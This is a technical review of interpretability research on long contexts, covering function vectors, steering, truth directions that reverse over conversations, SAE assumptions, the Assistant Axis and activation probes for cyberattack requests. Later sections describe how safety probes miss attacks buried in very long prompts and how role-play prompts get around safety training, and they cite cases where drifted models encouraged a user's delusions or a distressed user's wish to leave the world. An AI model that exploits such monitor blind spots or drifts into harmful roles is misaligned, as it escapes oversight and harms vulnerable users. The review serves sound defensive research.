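Suppose a prompt contains "France → Paris", "Japan → Tokyo" and several similar pairs, then ends with "Peru →". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson took the residual stream at the last arrow, at a middle layer, and patched it into the same place in a prompt with no examples, such as "Kenya →". The model then often answered with the country's capital. They called the patched activation a task vector.

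*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) builds a similar vector from individual attention heads. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with that head's average. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples. The highest-scoring heads attend most to the answers in the examples.

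Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether examples contribute separately to this vector. They blocked the last token's attention to all but one example and the query, which gave a vector for that example alone. They repeated this for every example and fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

With 3, 5 or 10 examples, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect. A preliminary check on two tasks with 20 examples gave similar results.

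However, the weight each example gets depends on what else is in the context, even though the contributions are still added together. In some prompts, two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, such as copying a word and changing its letters. When the examples could attend to one another, the heads shifted their attention towards the unambiguous ones.

More examples could strengthen the effect without changing how any head works. Suppose a head divides its attention between an attention sink and N examples, and the sink's pre-softmax score is 3 higher than each example's. Together, the examples receive N/(N + e³) of the attention, which is 20% with 5 examples, 50% with 20 and 83% with 100. Attention dilution can therefore reduce the attention on a single target while the total on a large group of similar targets increases. These figures come from a simplified model, not from measurements.

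### Why gradual evidence can change behaviour suddenly

Bigelow and colleagues describe examples and steering as two ways of changing the same quantity, the log-odds of a behaviour. If p is the probability of the behaviour, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. Their formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log-odds with no examples or steering, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and α determine how quickly the effect of the examples grows with N, m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of steering per unit of strength.

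For illustration, let b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then √N − 8.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 144 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples move the log-odds halfway to the switch at 64, but the behaviour is still so rare that a researcher who stopped there might conclude that examples hardly matter. Between 36 and 100 examples, the behaviour goes from unusual to normal. But each added example changes the log-odds less than the one before, so nothing inside this imaginary model changes suddenly.

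Steering moves the switching point. If am = 3, the log-odds reach zero at 25 examples, and if am = −3, they reach zero at 121. A steering vector that suppresses a behaviour in short tests could therefore fail in a long transcript because the accumulated examples outweigh it, even if its effect on the log-odds is unchanged.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about personality traits, with up to 128 earlier answers that all matched one trait. They also varied the steering strength and used the formula to predict the results for strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 across five traits for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the switching points. The formula did about as well on most of these measures in Qwen and Gemma models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed only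 a few examples to switch.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, in which every example supports the same behaviour. An agent's history is rarely so consistent. Steering followed the formula only up to a certain strength, after which the answers drifted towards chance, possibly because the activations follow a curved path. In a reproduction of earlier work on Llama 3.2 1B, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* gave the model sequences of numbers and found that its estimate of the distribution they came from lay along a curve in activation space. Steering in a straight line would eventually leave such a curve.

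### Does the model reorganise its representations?

The best-known evidence for a change of mechanism comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence but not the grid. The model had to predict a neighbour of the current word.

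Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot resembled the grid. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours on the grid, a quantity called Dirichlet energy. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which they took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make predictions.

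They also compared the accuracy curve with that of a model that only copies, and the two didn't match. But their copying model was perfect once the current word had appeared once, or twice in another version. Real heads could copy less reliably at first and improve with more repetitions. Larger grids delayed the sharp rise in accuracy, which fits both explanations because a larger grid has more connections to learn.

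Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Every word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is one of its neighbours, so induction heads, helped by previous token heads, can find valid answers by copying. The unmodified model reached about 0.90 accuracy on the same task.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
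| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous token heads | about 0.30 |

Ablating 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid visible in the plot. Ablating 32 previous token heads disrupted the grid. This makes sense if the grid is a by-product, since previous token heads add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour. Arditi produced the same grid without a language model by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours.

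This account doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many tokens, even though previous token heads are active from the start. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and a representation of the whole structure operate together. They mixed segments of walks on a grid with segments of walks on a ring, using the same words for both. When the mix was half grid and half ring, the two shapes appeared in separate sets of directions. The researchers expected the shapes to blend if the model were only copying.

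They then patched activations at the final word from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. Patching late layers almost fully transferred the preference for the grid, including for connections that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But those connections could have occurred in the grid prompt, where induction heads could already have retrieved them. The patch may only have carried over the retrieved answers, so this result doesn't require a second mechanism. A normalised version of Dirichlet energy doesn't support their account either. It should fall as the structure forms, but it went from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, a change smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076.

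Even if the model represents the whole grid, it may be unable to use that representation. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same geometry in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models continued the walk well when it was already part of their own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, although the geometry was about equally clear. An induction circuit would have this weakness, because the token just before the answer no longer matches a word in the walk.

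In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule from examples, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. They reached about 40% on the 4×4 grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. So they could often learn the rule but not apply it to a layout they had to infer. Similarly, when an agent reads a series of tool results, its activations might reflect how the files are connected without the model using that information in its next reply.

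The new geometry doesn't necessarily replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled circular order, the usual weekly order remained in the two strongest directions and the new order appeared in the next two. The model still learned to predict the new neighbours.

### Other signs of change

As examples accumulate, a model could also shift from relying on induction heads to relying on function-vector heads, or the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads do both jobs, they spared the top 2% of one kind when ablating the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with examples about as little as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector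 heads still reduced it significantly.

Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models on Olsson and colleagues' measure of how much earlier context helps with ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt also found heads that began training as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none that did the reverse. These changes happened during training, and every task prompt had ten examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the balance between the two kinds of head shifts as a trained model reads a hundred examples.

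A preliminary note from Anthropic suggests that the active features change as context builds up, even without a list of examples. In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared the features active in English paragraphs and in their French translations. Last sentences usually shared more features across the two languages than first sentences did. For unrelated paragraphs, last sentences shared fewer features than first sentences, so features that merely mark a late position can't explain the result. The model probably forms a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. A single mechanism working on more information could produce this, but Jermyn and Gurnee didn't test which components are responsible.

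### Tests that could separate the two accounts

The worked example shows why a sudden change in behaviour can't establish whether examples change the mechanism or only strengthen it. A better test would extract a function vector from prompts with 5 examples and scale it up. If examples only strengthen one mechanism, the scaled-up vector should reproduce the behaviour seen with 500 examples. In a similar exploratory experiment, Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with 0 to 128 examples. The vectors' direction changed suddenly after the first example, then moved slowly towards the 128-example direction. When the researchers gave all the vectors the same length, those computed with examples steered the model less than the one computed without any. We would not expect this if examples only strengthened one mechanism, but the vectors separated "yes" from "no" answers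 and may not capture what the examples taught.

Another test would be to identify the important heads at 5 examples and ablate them at 5, 50 and 500. If the mechanism has shifted to other heads, the ablation should remove a smaller share of the examples' effect at 500. Log-odds would be a better measure of that effect than probability, because a behaviour at 99.9% can lose much of its log-odds while its probability barely changes. Adding filler to the shorter prompts could keep the token count the same in all three.

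None of these studies ran such a test on an agent's transcript. Wan and colleagues came closest, but they averaged attention over every head in the final layer and counted any token within five positions of the matching one, which is too coarse to distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads. They also trained models to prefer the actions those models would have chosen with a shorter history. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B attended about 11% less to matching positions in its earlier replies and scored 2 to 5 points higher, depending on how much history it kept. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. Training can also change much else in a model, so a more direct test would replace some of the agent's repeated actions with different ones that have the same length and results, then check whether the tendency to repeat weakens and which heads account for the difference.

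## Do features and directions keep their meaning as a conversation grows?

Some directions don't keep their meaning as a conversation grows. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a direction that separates true from false answers on short questions can rank false answers above true ones after a few turns of conversation. This reversal mostly affects questions about the subject of the conversation, and it seems to depend much more on the role that the conversation gives the model than on the number of tokens. SAE features might change meaning in the same way, but researchers have tested this less directly. A direction that measures the model's role seems to keep its meaning better, at least over 15 turns.

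### A direction for true answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found the direction using yes-or-no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Gemma each question with both possible answers and recorded the residual stream while the model read the "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these recordings to tell true answers from false ones. It gives answer a to question q a score, φ(q, a), which is higher the more the answer looks true. Supplying both answers let the researchers see how the model represented each one, regardless of which it would have chosen.

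They summarised the results for a set of questions as a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the true answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. Suppose the true answer to the question about sound scores 3 and the false one scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the false answer now scores higher than the true one. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

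The first version of the direction failed when the researchers put a short exchange before each question. In the exchange, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model plays along by answering two sample questions wrongly. By the end of the exchange, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The regression may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is nearly always the true one in an ordinary prompt.

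Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on both questions with an empty context and questions that followed the opposite-day exchange. A direction that tracked the expected answer would now get about half of the training examples wrong, so the regression had to find one that tracked the truth even when the model's behaviour reversed. The results below use this stricter version unless stated otherwise. Some variation is normal even without a conversation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites earlier work in which truth directions did not always generalise cleanly from one phrasing to another.

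### What happened during the conversations

The researchers then inserted two prewritten conversations into Gemma's context as if the model had taken part in them. One is a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers tested general questions and questions about the conversation's topic at different points.

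The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, but for questions on the topic it fell below zero in both conversations, so the direction ranked the false answers above the true ones. The model's own answers also changed.

| Questions about | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
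| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues had expected the identity questions, such as whether the model is a large language model, to be independent of context. But accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model called itself a god, so a question that is generic in one conversation may be on topic in another. The percentages for consciousness and chakras are consistent with only about 20 questions each, so small differences in those rows mean little, but a fall from 77.8% to zero is too large to dismiss.

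The stricter direction was meant to track the truth even when the model answered falsely. It did so on opposite day but failed in the conversation about chakras. One possibility is that the model needs the real answer on opposite day to give the opposite one, whereas the character in the chakras conversation presents the false answers as true. The direction might then encode what is true according to the model's current role. The role and the real world agree on a question about sound in a vacuum, so the direction's reading doesn't change there.

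The regression may instead have failed to generalise to a new kind of prompt, since it was trained on the opposite-day exchange but on neither conversation. With only two conversations, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a high score no longer indicates a true answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the direction as a lie detector.

The problem also appeared with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction without knowing which answers are true. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 runs that reached at least 90% accuracy on general questions in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions. With logistic regression, the reversal appeared in roughly every layer where the direction worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the model.

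### Content and role, or length?

Lampinen and colleagues did not test filler as long as their conversations, which would have been the most direct way to rule out an effect of length. But several of their other comparisons make length an unlikely cause of the reversal. In one, the general questions and the questions about chakras came after the same conversation, and only the chakra questions reversed.

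The researchers also tested a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model disagree about whether they are conscious. The context grew with every message, but the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took one side and then the other. They also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review of anything problematic and the model criticises its own replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. If the number of tokens had caused the reversal, adding more should not have partly undone it.

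The topic alone isn't enough to change the margin much either. The researchers asked another model for a ten-page science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and presented it as the tested model's own writing. The margin for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. The stories probably had a weaker effect because the model can describe a character without having to speak as that character.

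The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies. For this test, the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation, changing them only where Gemma's replies required it. A transcript can therefore give a model a role even if another model wrote it, which could matter when an agent continues work that a different model began.

Model size may matter too. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to size itself or to the smaller model's weaker ability to use its context. In Qwen3-14B, the simpler direction also reversed on opposite day. The researchers couldn't usefully test that model on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of the questions correctly before the conversation began.

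Length can still cause harm by itself. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) compared task-adapted prompts with padding of the same length. The padding alone changed the geometry of the residual stream, made probes transfer less well and lowered task performance. Most of the shift in early layers was common to all examples, while the shift in later layers varied more between examples. Both patterns appeared with useful text and with padding, so a researcher can't tell from the size or shape of a shift whether the model has adapted to anything.

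Padding could therefore weaken a direction by moving activations away from those used to fit it. But this doesn't obviously explain why false answers would start scoring higher than true ones on only one topic. I think content and role better explain that reversal.

### Steering with the same direction at different points

If a direction changes its meaning, adding it to the activations might also have a different effect. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the last token before the answer to predict whether the model would say "Yes" or "No". In an empty context, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely on questions about consciousness and about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely.

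After the consciousness conversation, however, steering still worked in roughly the usual way, so a successful test in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another. The log-odds formula for examples and steering can't explain the reversal, because under that formula a long context can outweigh steering but can't reverse its effect.

Steering can also weaken without reversing. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that learns from single-turn responses how to make a model express a chosen concept. It then steers the model's hidden state at every token. The test combined ten unrelated requests into one conversation. From the second turn onwards, the method scored an average of 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately. At the tenth turn, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 without steering.

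At least half of this weakening may have been avoidable. In a second version, half of the training requests came after earlier turns of conversation, and the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. This suggests fitting a steering method on contexts like the ones where people will use it. But ten turns is short for an agent, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the extra tokens from the effect of what the earlier replies said.

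The steering results can't show whether the original factuality direction affects the model's answers, because Lampinen and colleagues measured that direction after the answer was already in the context, too late to influence the choice. They also note that they studied only a few concepts and few conversations, since each conversation needs its own questions, and that asking the question may itself change the model's role. They didn't identify the components that cause the reversal, so no circuit explains it yet.

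### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

Interpreting SAE features depends even more on stable meanings. A researcher usually labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then applies that label wherever the feature is active. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this may not be safe, although they didn't test any SAE features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines what SAE training assumes about a sequence of tokens.

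Let xₜ be the activation at token t, zₜ the list of feature strengths that the SAE assigns to it, and D the dictionary of feature directions. Leaving aside details that vary between SAEs, training minimises

Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) ]

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the activation. R is a penalty for using too many features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is a sum with a separate term for each token. Lubana and colleagues interpret it as a statement about which features are likely before the SAE has seen the activations. Turning the penalties into probabilities turns the sum into a product:

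P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product of identical factors means that each token's features are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the features active at one token give no information about those active at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at token 10 as at token 10,000. Training often discards token order as well. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled the activations before training because tokens from the same document tend to have very similar activations.

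Even with this assumption, features can stay consistent across tokens. For example, a feature for French text can be active on 300 French tokens in a row. But the SAE's training objective does not reward features for remaining stable across a passage.

Lubana and colleagues measured how far real activations depart from the assumption in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximated the activation at one token as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of that is due to chance, since 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 22% if the variance were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Still, activations clearly depend on earlier ones.

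They also estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at position t in many different texts, scaled them to the same length, and calculated

dimension at t = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts)

The estimate is 1 if the activations always point the same way and about k if they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

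Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more information and need more features to describe them. I don't think the measurement quite shows this, because it compares different texts. If each activation contained just one feature, but a different one in every text, the estimated dimension would still be high. The result does show that texts become more varied in activation space as they go on, which already departs from the SAE's assumption.

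If an activation does need more features than the SAE may use, the feature labels could be seriously misleading. Lubana and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with too low a limit on active features must assign different sets of features to some activations that are very close together. A gradual change in the model could then look like one feature switching off and another switching on, which someone reading the features might mistake for a change of mechanism.

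### Separating slow from fast information

Lubana and colleagues propose a different method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. It predicts one part from earlier activations, using a small attention layer, and describes the rest with an ordinary SAE. They assume independence between tokens only for this remainder. The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs.

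The predictable part mostly matched the slow-changing components of the activations, with a similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the same measure and were more similar to the fast-changing components, at 0.54. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event. In the first 350 tokens of chats, it clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's, which standard SAEs did much less well.

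This suggests that a standard SAE describes the latest word better than the situation in which it occurs. In an agent's run, its features might readily show that the current token belongs to a file path but show less clearly whether the agent is still diagnosing a bug or has started fixing it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used stories, short chats and similar text.

The evidence that the model uses the predictable part is limited. In a task like Park and colleagues' random walks, the researchers replaced this part of the final token's activation with the corresponding part for another word on the grid. The model's predictions changed as expected from the grid for 4 of 9 words, while edits to the other codes never had the intended effect. The predictable part also became less dominant in a later layer of Llama, about 81% of the way through. Lubana and colleagues suggest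 that standard SAEs may suit late layers better, because by then the model is preparing to output a specific next token.

Newer designs also try to add memory. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) carries feature activations forward from one token to the next. Its design matched standard SAEs in reconstruction when all were allowed the same number of features. Memory therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but this result doesn't show that the features keep their meaning for longer.

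### How SAEs perform beyond their training length

SAEs can also fail simply because the context is longer than any they were trained on. Early residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small were trained on passages of 128 tokens. Beyond that length, their reconstruction errors and the number of active features rose sharply. The SAEs for some later layers still worked tolerably at about 200 tokens, but those for early layers deteriorated almost immediately.

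GPT-2's learned position vectors probably explain part of this, because an SAE trained on 128 positions was never trained on the vector for position 500. But the position vectors are small compared with the activations in later layers, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rotary encoding changes only queries and keys, so SAEs for newer models that use it may be more robust.

Position has some effect even within the training length. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduces a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, reports reconstruction error by position for a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. The error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It was nearly flat after 100 tokens for SAEs on attention outputs, while for SAEs on MLP outputs it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024)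 therefore left out the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage to keep position from affecting the results.

*Llama Scope* trained SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in performance levelled off towards the end. This is far better than the GPT-2 result.

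The long documents also came from a different collection, so some of the 12% may be due to their content. A fairer comparison would use the beginning and end of the same documents, or move the same passage to a later position. Published measurements beyond the training length seem scarce, and those from *Llama Scope* stop at less than a tenth of the median context length in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions. This gap matters because researchers have begun to apply SAEs to web agents.

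A low reconstruction error would show that the SAE can still rebuild the activation, but not that its feature labels still fit. An average of 55 active features could also hide large changes in individual features. To check the labels, researchers would need to read the passages that activate each feature in short contexts and late in long ones.

### A direction that tracks the model's role

The best evidence that a direction found on short prompts can remain useful in longer conversations comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied how close a model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Another language model helped them write a list of 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and pirates, with five system prompts for each. They then asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B the same 240 questions under every prompt, which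 gave 1,200 replies per character from each model.

For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the replies in which the model played it. In all three models, the direction in which these averages differed most ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and other assistant-like roles at the other. Default behaviour lay almost at the assistant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for default replies minus the average for fully played roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily, and steering towards it reduced harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get around safety training.

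These results came from single replies. The researchers also had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed in their usual range. They moved much further from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The drift occurred in all three models and with all three simulated users.

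From the content of the latest message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the models close to the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it.

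A model could also move back toward the assistant end. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it started far from that end. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it was back in its usual range, and it then refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the runs. As in the argument about consciousness, the model's position along the direction moved back and forth with the content while the context kept growing.

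Position on the axis was loosely related to harmful behaviour. The researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 openings, and followed each with 440 harmful requests in separate two-turn conversations. The further an opening had moved the model from the assistant end, the more harmful its next replies tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. The role itself also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon was more harmful. For longer conversations, the evidence for this link is limited to a few case studies.

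To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to an activation at position 2, which moves it to 5, and doesn't change an activation at position 8. Unlike ordinary steering, the formula doesn't affect the model while the model is behaving normally.

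The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their original replies, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. They had compared many settings on these same measures, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

They then replayed the users' messages from conversations that had gone wrong. Without capping, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about discovering a conscious AI, and Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and Llama recognised the signs of distress. But the cap was active from the first token, so the models never drifted. The replays show that capping can prevent drift, but they don't test whether it works on a model that has already drifted for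 many turns, which is the situation where Lampinen and colleagues found that steering worked in reverse.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks whether an answer is true, and found that the model's role could interfere with it. Lu and colleagues measured the role itself, so their direction should detect a change of role. Running both measurements on the same conversations would show whether the factuality margin reverses when the model leaves the assistant end of the axis. If it does, researchers could use the axis to tell when to stop trusting other directions.

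It is uncertain how well the axis would work in an agent. Coding conversations caused little drift, which is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues used simulated users, switched off Qwen's reasoning and included no frontier models. Their conversations also consisted of messages from a user, whereas most of a coding agent's context is tool output. A web page or file written in another voice could give the model a new role without the user saying anything.

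## Do probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones?

A probe can fail on a long input even when its direction still represents the same concept. Many probes score each token separately and then combine the scores into one classification of the whole text, and a method of combining them that works on a few hundred tokens can fail on a few hundred thousand. In tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a probe that averaged its token scores missed nearly all attack requests in very long prompts. Another probe, which scored each prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text, missed about 3%, although it was also trained only on short prompts.

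### A request among a million tokens of code

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it takes less compute than running a second language model on every request. The researchers trained the probes on one middle layer, using about 3,200 prompts. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

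To make long harmless prompts, the researchers started with coding requests from real users. They asked Gemini to recall GitHub repositories related to each request, kept those with permissive licences, and added the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's context limit. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attack prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

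A probe flags a prompt if its combined score exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on separate short prompts and treated a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
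| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The paper gives the number of long attack prompts as both 1,718 and 436, but most of the miss rates fit a set of 231. If the set had 231 prompts, the averaging probe missed 229 and the rolling-window probe missed 7. The rates in the last row don't fit the same totals, so that probe may have had a different test set. The gap between its 1.34% miss rate and the rolling-window probe's 3.03% therefore means little.

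The ranking of the probes doesn't depend on the exact threshold. With a heavier penalty for false alarms, the averaging probe missed every long attack, the attention probe missed 92.21%, and the rolling-window probe missed 9.96%, up from 3%.

### Why averaging fails

The simplest probe in the table has one direction, w. If xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens, its score for the prompt is

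score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Suppose a probe averages its scores across all the tokens in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Suppose also that a harmful request contains 200 tokens that each score +10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (200 × 10 − 800)/1,000 = +1.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1.0, so the probe misses the request even though its 200 tokens still score +10 each.

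A lower threshold wouldn't help much. The average for the long attack is −0.998, compared with −1 for a prompt with no attack, and harmless prompts probably differ from one another by far more than 0.002.

The attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens to weight more heavily. But it turns its attention scores into weights with softmax, so it is subject to the same dilution as an attention head. If the 200 harmful tokens have attention scores 5 higher than the rest, they receive 97% of the weight in the short prompt and 3% in the long one. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which contradicts their statement that softmax weighting makes it trigger too often on long contexts.

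Training on long prompts fixes the problem without changing the probe's design. The probe can then learn the larger lead in attention scores that a long context requires, which short prompts do little to encourage. But this training cost 22 times as much. The activations did not fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

Classifiers that read text instead of activations can fail in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, to judge the requests, and it missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) examined models built to detect unsafe text and found that their attention to the unsafe passage fell as the surrounding text grew. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage to prevent this dilution, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone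 doesn't explain the loss of attention.

### Taking the maximum instead

A probe can also score a prompt by its highest token score alone. In the example, the maximum is +10 whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 900,000, because adding low-scoring tokens cannot reduce it.

But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. In the Gemini study, a probe trained with attention weights but tested with maxima caught every long attack. It also flagged 43.97% of the long ordinary prompts, compared with 1.88% of the short ones.

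As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages the scores within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues adapted this idea from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). In the example, a window inside the harmful request still averages +10, while a window with one stray +10 token among harmless ones averages only +0.1. The real probe uses learned attention weights within each window, so a stray token could count for more.

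How the probe learned its token scores also matters. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the rolling-window probe's averages with maxima during testing, the probe flagged only 1.85% of long ordinary prompts and missed 1.73% of long attacks. The probe trained with attention weights may have done so much worse because its training rarely penalised a high score on a token with little weight. But even a probe trained with maxima flagged 82.14% of long ordinary prompts, and results for probes that use maxima varied widely between training runs.

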